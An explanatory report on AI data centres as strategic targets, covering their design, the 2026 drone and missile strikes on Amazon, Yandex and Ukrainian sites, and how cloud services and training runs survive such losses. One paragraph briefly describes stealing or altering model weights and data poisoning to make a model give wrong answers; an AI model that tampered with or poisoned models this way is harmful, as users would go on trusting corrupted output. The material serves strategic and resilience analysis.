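# AI data centres as strategic targets: attack, defence and the systems that depend on them

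## AI data centres and the reasons a state might attack them

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings close together, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The largest draw as much electricity as a city and cost tens of billions of dollars. Companies build them as commercial property, but armed forces, banks and public services increasingly depend on them. In 2026 data centres became targets in war. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, and Ukrainian drones hit those of the Russian internet company Yandex in October. Some strategists also expect states to threaten data centres to stop a rival from building an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. What an attack would achieve depends on what runs in the building and what the attacker wants.

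### What the buildings contain

AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, along with chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. People in the field call the chips' computing power "compute". Operators pack the chips tightly into racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall, to shorten the distance data travels between them. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts.

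Most of the other equipment on the site powers the racks or removes their heat. Air cannot cool hardware this dense, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a water circuit, and chillers or cooling towers outside release it. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on or near the site, or from both. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages. The plans for one of the data centres in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI developer Anthropic, include 238 of them. Network cables connect the racks so that many thousands of chips can work on one job, and optical fibre connects the site to its users. A site can therefore stop working if its power, cooling or connections fail, even if every chip is intact.

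### Training, inference and ordinary cloud services

Training is the long computation that produces a model from data. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a recent training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, took about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The run produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

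Running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task is called inference. By Ostrovsky's figures, one chatbot reply takes roughly 10<sup>14</sup> operations, so a training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. But with around a billion users, inference still requires a lot of computation in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training.

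The public wouldn't notice an outage at a training cluster, which would only delay its owner's work. When an inference cluster goes down, everyone using the model loses access immediately unless the operator can send their requests elsewhere. Distance is not a major obstacle to rerouting them. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a long reply takes about ten seconds to generate. It is harder to have a second site with spare chips and a copy of the model's weights.

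Ordinary cloud services, such as storage, databases, email, payment systems and company websites, predate AI services and do not need AI chips. A data centre can host them without running any AI, but many sites do both, including two of the Yandex sites that Ukraine hit, as Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk to AI*. AI software also increasingly relies on these ordinary services. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, uses databases, storage and queues throughout, and Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes GPU inference as one component of longer workflows that conventional cloud systems coordinate. An agent can therefore stop working because a database is down, even while its model is still running elsewhere.

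### Regions, availability zones and the control plane

Cloud companies arrange their data centres on the expectation that some will fail. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its network into regions, each a physical location with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and networking, so a problem in one zone should not spread to another. AWS reports 124 zones in 39 regions. Zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, close enough for customers to keep live copies of the same data in several zones.

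AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the disasters that should not strike two zones together: loss of utility power or water, severed fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The list does not include war, and the design relies on failures being local and more or less independent. An enemy can deliberately attack buildings 100 kilometres apart on the same morning.

The zones also share software. The control plane is the software that manages a cloud platform's machines and applications. It starts new servers, finds physical machines with room for them, attaches storage and grants permissions. The data plane does the everyday work, such as reading a file or running a server that has already started. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that control planes have more components and so fail more often. When one fails, servers already running may continue, but customers may be unable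 to start the replacements they need after losing a building. After an AWS outage of this kind in October 2025, theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, concluded that spreading a service over several zones protects against physical failures within a region but not against the failure of a control plane that all the zones use.

### Large, fixed, few and slow to replace

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put its IT power, the electrical capacity of its computing hardware, at 946 megawatts in early November, and Epoch's newer estimate is 1,246 megawatts. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The next largest are Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site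 at Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top few could easily be wrong.

Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centre sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the five largest have 28% of that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the sites it covers hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. If power is a fair proxy for compute, the top five hold about an eighth of the world's total and Colossus 2 perhaps 4%. That is a large share for one site, but losing it would have little effect on the world's total for long. The global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and at that pace new chips elsewhere would make up for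 the loss of Colossus 2 in about two weeks.

A single data centre can provide a large share of one developer's computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s across all its sites (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick). Abilene alone now holds the equivalent of 1.02 million. OpenAI's total has grown considerably since the end of 2025, but losing Abilene would still be a serious setback for the company.

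AI data centres cannot be hidden, because their cooling units, rows of generators and substations show up clearly from above. Local permit files often give the address and the number of generators. If a nonprofit can find the sites with commercial satellite images, a state can too. But neither can see who is using the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and the arrangements for any one site are often secret.

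Data centres are slow to replace, though estimates vary a lot. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports build times of just over a year to about 3.6 years. The quickest builders take less time. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the Memphis site went from land clearing in February 2025 to a first working cluster that October, and reached 946 megawatts by June 2026. An existing building next door and gas turbines just across the state line helped speed up the work. Owners who need a new grid connection can wait much longer. According to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*, an American grid connection that took 12 to 18 months in 2022 now takes four years or more, and manufacturers need two to four years to deliver a large transformer. An owner whose substation survived an attack could avoid most of these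 delays.

An attack can also destroy chips, which some countries would struggle to replace. Epoch estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. A rich American company can order more chips, but Russia cannot easily do so, so the same damage can set one country back by months and another by years. The supercomputers in Yandex's data centres use American-designed Nvidia chips, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the strikes will probably set back Russian AI for that reason.

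### Facility, model and dependent system

An attacker can target the facility, the model, or the outside system that relies on the model. People often treat these as one target, but harming one does not necessarily harm the others.

A kinetic attack, meaning one that uses physical force such as a drone or missile strike, can wreck a data centre's halls, power supply or cooling and stop whatever is running there. If the owner of a model keeps a copy of its weights elsewhere, the model can run again once someone loads that copy onto other chips.

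An attacker can target the model itself without damaging the building. A thief who copies the weights ends the owner's exclusive use of the model, but the owner still has it. An intruder can alter the weights, or a saboteur can secretly add material to the training data to change how the model behaves (data poisoning). The service then keeps running but gives wrong answers, and users who would notice an outage may go on trusting it for weeks.

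The dependent system might be a bank's payment service or an army's map of the battlefield. It can fail while the data centre and the model are both working, because a cable is cut or a login service is down. If its designers gave it a fallback, it can also keep running after both are lost. Of the three, the dependent system is the one whose failure hurts people outside the AI industry, and an attacker can learn almost nothing about it from satellite images.

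### What the attacker wants

States have at least three reasons to attack AI infrastructure: to weaken an enemy's forces, to inflict economic harm, and to stop a rival's AI project. These reasons lead to quite different lists of targets.

Some military systems run on commercial clouds. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia give the examples of Ukraine's battlefield management system Delta, which runs on the public cloud, and the American military's Maven Smart System, which AWS hosts. To disable such a system, an attacker has to hit the site that is serving it at the time. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where they keep each customer's work, and they can move that work between regions. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American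 or Israeli forces used the data centres it hit, so Iran can have had little confidence that the strikes would hurt those forces. A large, visible data centre is a poor target for disrupting military systems unless the attacker has good intelligence about what runs there. A smaller military site, or the links between the cloud and the troops, may be a better target.

Economic harm is much easier to cause, because disrupting nearly any customer will do and the attacker does not have to know where a particular one is hosted. A cloud region that serves banks, shops and phone apps is an ideal target, even if it contains no AI chips. Jarnecki and Sylvia describe two kinds of harm in the Gulf. Payments and banking broke down for ordinary people, which made them feel the effects of the war, and foreign technology companies had a reason to reconsider investing there. A giant training campus in rural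 Texas would be a bad target for this sort of attack because, although it costs far more, few people would notice on the day it stopped.

That campus is a top target for an attacker who wants to stop a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes states sabotaging a rival's bid for AI dominance by methods ranging from covert cyber-attacks that degrade training runs to physical strikes on data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares training to designing and prototyping a new aircraft, and inference to flying the existing fleet. By this comparison, attacking the data centres that run inference would disrupt AI systems already in use, but preventing the next generation requires reaching the sites where models are trained.

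AI development is rarely confined to one building, however. Ostrovsky points out that developers spend many times as much compute on experiments and dead ends as on the final training run, so destroying the cluster that hosts the final run would leave most of the research effort intact if that research happens elsewhere. A developer that lost its training site could also move chips from paying customers to research, though it would lose revenue. Epoch AI's best guess is that companies will keep training each large model at a single site in the near term, but they could link several sites by fibre. A strike on one campus would therefore probably delay a well-supplied developer rather than stop it, and any finished model whose weights are also stored elsewhere would survive.

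Besides buildings, Clancy and Naugle list the supply of chips, electricity and water, the data sets, and the skilled workforce as things a rival might try to degrade. A rival could also use an information campaign to feed local opposition to new data centres and their power lines, which would be slower than a missile strike but much easier to deny.

Attacks will often mix these purposes, which are hard to separate when one data centre serves several companies. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor as well as its owner, SpaceXAI. A state that bombed it to stop SpaceXAI's next model would also be attacking the other two companies and everyone using their products that day.

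## The strikes on data centres in 2026

Russia bombed data centres in 2022, though news reports often describe 2026 as the first year in which armed forces did so. The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity, points out in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) that Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Ukrainian government data centres had been among the first targets of Russia's cruise missiles. Commercial targets were new in 2026. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes Iran's strikes of March 2026 as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. By mid-October the United States, Russia and Ukraine had attacked data centres too.

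### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Before sunrise on 1 March, early in its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed drones, which explode on impact. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. RUSI's analysts attribute that damage to debris from a nearby strike, while Amazon attributes it to a drone that landed close to the building, so Iran may not have been aiming at the site. The analysts think it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the two Emirati sites, because its strikes elsewhere in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target for a Shahed.

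According to Amazon, quoted in the Associated Press report *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the drones damaged the buildings' structure and cut power to the equipment, and water used against the fires did further damage in some places. The disruption was severe for customers in the UAE but barely noticeable in Europe or America, which helps explain why accounts of its scale differ. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it extensive, "affecting everything from banking to consumer services". Chan calls it localised and limited in comparison with earlier AWS software failures, which took down services all over the world.

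Iran justified the strikes on military grounds. After the strikes, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's forces that answers directly to its supreme leader, told state media that it wanted to identify the facilities' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This is consistent with RUSI's judgement that Iran probably did not know whose work the sites were hosting. The IRGC also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. According to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, the list included sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, the company that built the American military's Maven system.

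On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. CSIS reports that the site held salary data. CNN reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's strikes, but does not name it. The Bank Sepah site is the most likely candidate, though Israel was also bombing Tehran and may have carried out the 11 March strike.

Iran then attacked Amazon in Bahrain again, but published dates for the attack differ. An article from Georgia Tech cites a *Financial Times* report of a drone strike on an Amazon data centre there on 1 April. CNN dates the "initial" attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April. That cannot be the date of the first attack, because the *Financial Times* report appeared four weeks earlier and the site damaged on 1 March was also in Bahrain. CNN may have meant 1 April, or there may have been another attack at the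 end of the month. Iranian state media also claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, which is weaker evidence than a statement from Oracle would be.

The next attack came on 21 July, when Iran struck the Amazon site in Bahrain with missiles. Iran said it did so because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. It claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in the country with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Amazon declined to comment to CNN, but satellite images showed extensive damage. In September AWS told customers that it could not recover data they had kept only in Bahrain or in one of its UAE zones.

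Iran has continued to threaten data centres. In mid-October, its security chief warned that Iran would target them and the undersea cables connected to them if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

### Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres

Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's data centres in the middle of September. Its defence ministry said on 26 September that the sites "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". The next day it captioned a drone picture "Digital detox" on social media and added "Mandatory!", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). The joke doesn't fit the military explanation well, because a digital detox is meant for people who use the internet too much.

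The Institute for the Study of War, an American group that publishes daily assessments of the fighting, has a different explanation. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the institute thinks Russia was having setbacks on the battlefield and looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine, including weakening its economy.

InternetUA's *Хмарні мішені* (2026) ("Cloud Targets") counts about ten Kyiv data centres damaged or destroyed in September. Most belonged to internet providers, web hosts and telecoms companies, and several were in ordinary office buildings. The best-documented attacks on the capital, from InternetUA and Meduza, are these:

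| Date (2026) | Site in Kyiv | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | De Novo, a cloud provider | Damage from an indirect hit |
| 23–26 September | Sites used by the internet providers Etherlink, Pavutyna and Utels | Damage to network equipment and data centres; warnings of outages |
| 25 September | Datagroup, a telecoms company | Damage; services continued from backup sites |
| 26 September | Cosmonova, a server host | Complete shutdown; several television channels lost their broadcasts |
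| 27 September | Vodafone Ukraine, a mobile operator | An attack on its data centre; extent of damage undisclosed |
| 29 September | Parkovyi, a second attack | Complete shutdown by 1 October |
| September | MiroHost, a web host | Total loss of its Ukrainian capacity |
| About 1 October | A data centre on Predslavynska Street | Total destruction |

The list is probably incomplete because Ukraine restricts what companies may publish about where their equipment is. Russia also claimed hits that nobody has confirmed, including two on De Novo on 17 and 30 September.

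The attack of 23 September caused internet problems for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukraine's digital ministry. Two days later, the drone that hit the Datagroup building killed four people. Rescuers found three of them in the car park outside. Datagroup reported no injuries among its own staff, and its customers' data survived. According to TechSpot, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the strikes had interrupted access to air-raid warnings on mobile phones. If so, an attack on a web host could endanger people elsewhere by leaving them without warning of later missiles.

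Russia said it was targeting intelligence data. Ukrainian officials told the Institute for the Study of War that they saw no sign of damage to military or state communications. They would have had good reason to hide such damage, but no evidence of it has appeared, and the visible losses were all civilian.

Russia continued its strikes through October and extended them to southern Ukraine. *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, counts six strikes on five data centres in the defence ministry's reports for the month. The ministry named a UkrSibbank site in Kyiv, which it said its forces had struck twice, along with Datagroup again, Hosting-UA and Tenet in Odesa, and RX-Name in Mykolaiv. These are Russian claims, and Sputnik does not describe the damage, but the list does show that Russia was willing to call a commercial bank's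 data centre a military target.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

On 8 October, Ukrainian drones hit the Yandex data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. They hit the company's data centre in the Kaluga region, south-west of Moscow, on 9 October, and a third near Vladimir, to the east, on 11 October. Ukraine called the strikes retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Benson (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Ukraine had for months been bombing infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, but had not attacked data centres before.

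Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, runs a search engine, email, payments, taxis, food delivery and a cloud business that hosts other companies' services. Within four days, two of its six data centres had stopped completely and a third had lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

The effects went well beyond Yandex's own customers. News sites, Pulkovo airport in St Petersburg, the app of Vkusno i Tochka, the restaurant chain that replaced McDonald's in Russia, and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar all had trouble. Some users of Yandex Pay found their money frozen, and one complained of having no money left for food. Yandex replied that the funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or meals, and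 users reported similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. On 12 October, four days after the first strike, Yandex had still not restored full service.

On Wednesday 14 October, Ukrainian drones hit a site that KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* calls Russia's biggest data centre. This is probably the strike that the Council on Foreign Relations article places in the same week, on a site that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* instead calls Yandex's Kaluga site the largest. Both could be right if one counts planned capacity and the other counts operating capacity. An unfinished data centre has few or no users to cut off, so the Sberbank strike makes more sense as an attempt to hold back Russia's computing capacity than as an attempt to disrupt daily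 life. KSL's report also describes the whole series of strikes as an apparent attack on Russia's AI ambitions. Ukraine said the strikes were retaliation, and the choice of Yandex fits both motives.

### The Vilnius fire and the count of attacks

At about two in the morning on 18 October, somebody tried to burn down premises that SpaceX rents in Vilnius, Lithuania, for equipment from its satellite internet network, Starlink. The premises are on the grounds of the Delska data centre, according to Daily Baltic's *Arson attempt targets SpaceX premises housing Starlink equipment* (2026). A security guard quickly put out the fire, and the equipment kept working. Vilmantas Vitkauskas, the head of Lithuania's crisis management centre, said the company had received a warning a day or two earlier.

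Daily Baltic's *Two men suspected of terrorism over Starlink arson attempts* (2026) reports that by the end of the month Germany was holding two men in their twenties, both residents of the country, whom Lithuanian prosecutors suspect of terrorism. The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries* (2026) reports that Lithuanian police believe the same pair attacked Starlink equipment in Bulgaria and had links to the people behind another attack in Poland. Vitkauskas blamed Russia and said it was trying to disrupt Starlink, on which Ukrainian forces depend. Police said only that they were investigating possible Russian links. The pattern across three countries suggests that the arsonists were targeting the satellite equipment and that the data centre happened to be next to it. This was therefore at most an indirect attack on a data centre, though the same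 method would work against one.

The most widely repeated count of attacks is 27 by 17 October 2026. CEOBS calls this a conservative estimate and links to NBC News for it. The figure is believable, because there is better evidence than the attacker's own claim for roughly two dozen strikes by that date. The exact number depends on whether a second hit on the same building counts as a new attack and whether a telecoms node counts as a data centre. Including Russia's claims could push the total well above 27. More attacks followed in the second half of October.

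### What the attackers gained

The clearest gain was disruption of civilian life, and Ukraine caused much more of it per strike than Russia did. Russia hit about ten data centres in Kyiv in September, which made internet access patchy, cut off some television channels and ruined a number of hosting companies. Ukraine hit three and disrupted payments, transport and deliveries across Russia and in several neighbouring countries. This is probably because a large part of Russian daily life depended on Yandex services housed in six buildings, while Kyiv's internet runs through many small companies with separate equipment. Ukrainian providers told reporters that this made a complete shutdown unlikely. Some Ukrainian companies have responded by moving their data abroad, so Russia's later strikes may achieve less than its first ones.

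RUSI's analysts add two economic motives to those usually given for Iran's strikes: forcing Gulf states to use up scarce air-defence missiles, and hurting the American technology companies that drive the US stock market, which would also damage President Trump's economic record. The Gulf suits these aims because its AI industry is tied to the American side in the war. According to CNN, the six Gulf monarchies have pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investment with the United States, on condition that they give up equivalent Chinese technology.

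It is less certain whether the strikes have scared investors away. Helima Croft of RBC Capital Markets told CNN that they undermine confidence in the region. Insurance has become more expensive, and the UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for the huge Stargate campus, which Iran has threatened by name, though the review may not lead to cancellation. But the Gulf states still have the money and cheap energy that attracted the industry, and CNN found them still committed to AI. Iran has probably made it more expensive to build in the Gulf, but there is little evidence yet of how much building it has prevented.

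Iran and Russia both said they were hitting systems that served enemy forces, but neither has shown that the strikes affected those forces.

The historian Phillips O'Brien nonetheless argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that data centres are effective targets. He calls the strategic effects of the Vladimir strike instantaneous and expects every side in future wars to treat such sites as legitimate targets. He also expects attacks on them in conflicts short of war, as more people learn how important they are. He bases part of his case on information warfare, which he now considers "far more important than tanks". In his view, Russia has achieved more by influencing politics in America and Europe than with its army, so a strike that damages the systems it uses for that influence could matter more than one that destroys armoured vehicles.

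The evidence for that last step is poor. After the Yandex strikes, some cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49% of its usual level, and President Zelensky said that there was less hatred on social media because there were fewer bots. Others soon disputed the claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Even if the 49% figure is accurate, it may be weak evidence that there was less propaganda. "Bot traffic" usually covers all automated visits to websites, including those made by the programs that index pages for Yandex's search engine. Knocking out half of Yandex's data centres could therefore cut bot traffic sharply even if every propagandist kept posting.

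O'Brien also sees Russian efforts to play down the strikes as a sign of real worry. But a government that had suffered little would also play them down, so these efforts are weak evidence either way.

His broader claim is stronger. A few drones caused days of disruption in a country of over 140 million people, so such strikes are an effective way to harm civilians and businesses. But nothing so far shows that they change what happens at the front or make a government more willing to stop fighting. Russia's strikes in September led to Ukrainian strikes in October, and Russia reported another six attacks that month.

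### The effect on AI development

Iran hit ordinary cloud facilities that served banks, businesses and apps in the Gulf, and Russia hit telecoms and hosting companies. None of the sites struck was a frontier training cluster. Stargate, the one Gulf project on the scale of the largest American sites, has faced threats but no reported strike.

Yandex comes closest to being an AI target. It trains its models on three supercomputers, all in the data centres that Ukraine attacked. Losing them would harm Yandex because their Nvidia chips, A100s from 2020, are hard to replace. According to Meduza, it was still not known on 12 October whether the machines had survived. Some may have, since Yandex said that only part of the infrastructure at Kaluga was out of action.

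Even if all those chips are gone, the effect on the most advanced AI will be very small. Tom's Hardware puts the Kaluga site's capacity at 63 megawatts, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2. A university close to the Kremlin has estimated that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the strikes will have minimal effect on the global race.

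This limits what anyone can learn from the 2026 strikes about using force to stop a dangerous AI project. The strikes show that cheap drones can reach and shut down large, well-known buildings, even deep inside a country that is at war and has every reason to expect attacks. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen to a developer with several sites, spare chips and copies of its model weights in other places, since nobody has yet attacked one. They also don't show how a nuclear-armed state would respond to losing an AI project it considered vital, because Russia's was not in contention for the lead in AI.

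### Pollution near the sites

Press coverage of the strikes has mostly been about lost services. Eoghan Darbyshire, writing for CEOBS, points out that the smoke and run-off may also harm people who live nearby, and that almost nobody has studied the risk. A large data centre contains many materials that can pollute when they burn, including diesel for the generators, backup batteries, coolant, plastic cable insulation and circuit boards. Firefighting water can then carry the residue into drains and soil.

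How serious this is depends on what burned, how long it burned and which way the wind was blowing, and there are no published measurements from the 2026 fires that would settle it. Many people could be exposed, because companies tend to put data centres near the cities they serve. Several of the sites that Russia hit in Kyiv were inside office blocks. CEOBS published a photograph of the Yandex fire that shows smoke rising at night behind blocks of flats.

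## How a data centre's services can survive a physical attack

A service can keep running after its data centre is destroyed if another site has a copy of its data and enough idle computers to run it. Cloud companies arrange for both, and this works well against fires and power cuts. It worked much less well in 2026, because Iran and Ukraine hit more sites than the companies had prepared to lose.

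### How work moves to another site

Monitoring software constantly checks whether servers are responding. When a site stops responding, the software sends users' requests to servers elsewhere that already run the same program and hold a current copy of its data. Users may not notice the switch. Fortune (2026) reports that data centres within one availability zone take over from each other like this every day just to balance the load.

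A program that ran only at the lost site takes longer to recover. Its owner has to start new servers elsewhere, load the last saved copy of the disk onto them and direct users to the new location. Any changes made after that copy was saved are lost. On 2 March, AWS reported that some of its own services had already shifted traffic away from its damaged zone in Bahrain and were improving, but that customers' servers and disks there needed more time (notice reproduced by the outage tracker IsDown, 2026). It advised customers who needed to recover sooner to restore from saved copies or start replacements in another zone or region. Customers can start replacements only if the control plane is still running.

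Moving work can also spread the disruption, because it suddenly increases the load on the surviving sites. On 8 October, after the first strike on Yandex, outages spread across the Russian internet. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* suggests that Yandex's attempt to redistribute the load may have caused some of them.

### How much spare capacity a company needs

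Suppose a company has *n* equal sites, which on average are a fraction *u* full at the busiest time of day. Together they are doing *nu* sites' worth of work. If *k* sites are lost, the other *n* − *k* can take over everything only if *nu* ≤ *n* − *k*, which means that *u* can be at most (*n* − *k*)/*n*. For a company with six sites, this gives:

| Sites lost | Highest average use that leaves enough room | Capacity to buy, relative to the work | Work that still fits if the sites were 83% full |
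|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1.2 times | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 1.5 times | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 2 times | 60% |

Planning for one loss is fairly cheap, but planning for three means buying twice as much hardware as the work needs.

Yandex planned for one. It regularly held drills in which it shut down one of its six data centres and shifted the load to the others, according to a BBC News Russian report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. In October it lost two completely and part of a third. If Yandex had been running at the 83% limit, it would have had room for between 60% and 80% of its work. (The Russian technology site CNews counts five Yandex data centres. With five, the company could have survived the loss of three only by running at 40%.)

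Yandex's actual capacity use isn't public, but its actions suggested it had no capacity to spare. After the third strike, its cloud division declared an emergency, called its remaining set-up unstable and stopped granting customers extra capacity, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. It also advised customers to rent backup capacity from its competitors. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took the emergency mode to mean that Yandex had run out of spare capacity.

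The formula is too strict when some work can wait. A company that can pause half its work, such as training runs and overnight data processing, could fill six sites completely and still keep its urgent services going after losing three. But the formula is too generous in assuming that any site can do any other site's work, because spare servers can't restore service to a customer whose only copy of the data was in the building that burned.

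Planning for the loss of one site was reasonable when the threat was accidents. If each of six sites has a 1% chance of being down on a given day, and the failures are independent, three or more will be down together about once in 140 years. But an enemy that has just hit one site may well hit another the next day. Repairs are also too slow to help. Experts told the newspaper Kommersant that Yandex would need about six months to replace its damaged equipment, so the second and third strikes came before it had recovered from the first. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) similarly explains that standard cloud backup arrangements failed in the Gulf because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

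### The data that Amazon and Yandex lost

On 15 September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced which customer data it had permanently lost. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that in the UAE the company gave up on recovering data stored only in zone mec1-az2, but was still working on the other two zones, mec1-az1 and mec1-az3. In Bahrain it gave up on recovering any data stored only in that region, whichever zone it was in.

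Bahrain is the more worrying case because a customer there could have followed the usual advice to keep live copies in several zones and still lost everything. A second Bahrain zone had failed in April, taking the whole region offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports Amazon's explanation that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand.

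Most customers in the two regions had moved to other regions before Amazon announced the losses. They did so by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to the Amazon notice quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Customers permanently lost data if they had no copy outside the damaged area and had not got their data out in time. Amazon did not say how many customers this affected.

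By 10 November, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of the data in its cloud, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The other 2.84%, which could be roughly 100,000 terabytes, is gone. Yandex says that customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. It had automatically copied files in its cloud storage to several data centres, but customers who rented virtual machines (simulated computers that run on Yandex's servers) had to arrange their own backups or pay for them. Many people probably assumed that "the cloud" backed up their data automatically. Yandex has since turned backups on by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) ("Access to More Than 97% of Yandex Cloud Data Restored").

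Compute is much harder to protect than data. A company can copy a file to another country in minutes or hours and keep it on a cheap disk, but to back up a hall full of GPUs it has to buy or rent a second hall, which provides no protection if it is already busy. The security news site SecurityLab reported that by 14 October Yandex had moved its critical services to reserve sites but had not yet restored the damaged equipment. By early December, according to the business daily Vedomosti, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files on Yandex Disk, its online storage service, but less than half of the six months that experts had allowed for replacing equipment had passed.

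### What a training run loses

A training run can survive the destruction of its cluster because its progress is saved in files. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the current model weights, the running totals that the training method needs for each weight, and a record of how far the run has got through the data. Another cluster with the checkpoint, the code and the training data can continue the run from the last checkpoint.

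Checkpoints are large but quite easy to move. At about 12 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights has a checkpoint of 12 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about 16 minutes. A developer who keeps every checkpoint in the same building could lose months of computation in an attack, but sending one to another site every night would limit the loss to a day or so.

Finding somewhere to continue a run is likely to delay it more than the lost computation does. Suppose an attack destroys the cluster 60 days into a 90-day run, and the only available replacement has a third as many chips. The last 30 days of work would then take about 90, even if engineers could move the software immediately. A developer with large clusters elsewhere could interrupt other work and finish sooner, but a developer with no other cluster would have to rent or build one. Yandex had moved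 all three of its supercomputers to a new location by late October, so at least some of that hardware probably survived, but most owners of a bombed cluster could not count on that.

### Copies abroad and smaller sites

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, considers copies in other regions the cheapest way to protect data. He advises paying the higher transfer charges to keep a copy well away from the original (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). To protect against war, that copy should usually be in another country, though some laws require certain data to stay in its home country. A copy abroad prevents permanent loss, but it won't keep a service running unless there are also computers abroad to run it. For an AI developer, each extra copy of the model weights also gives spies another opportunity to steal them.

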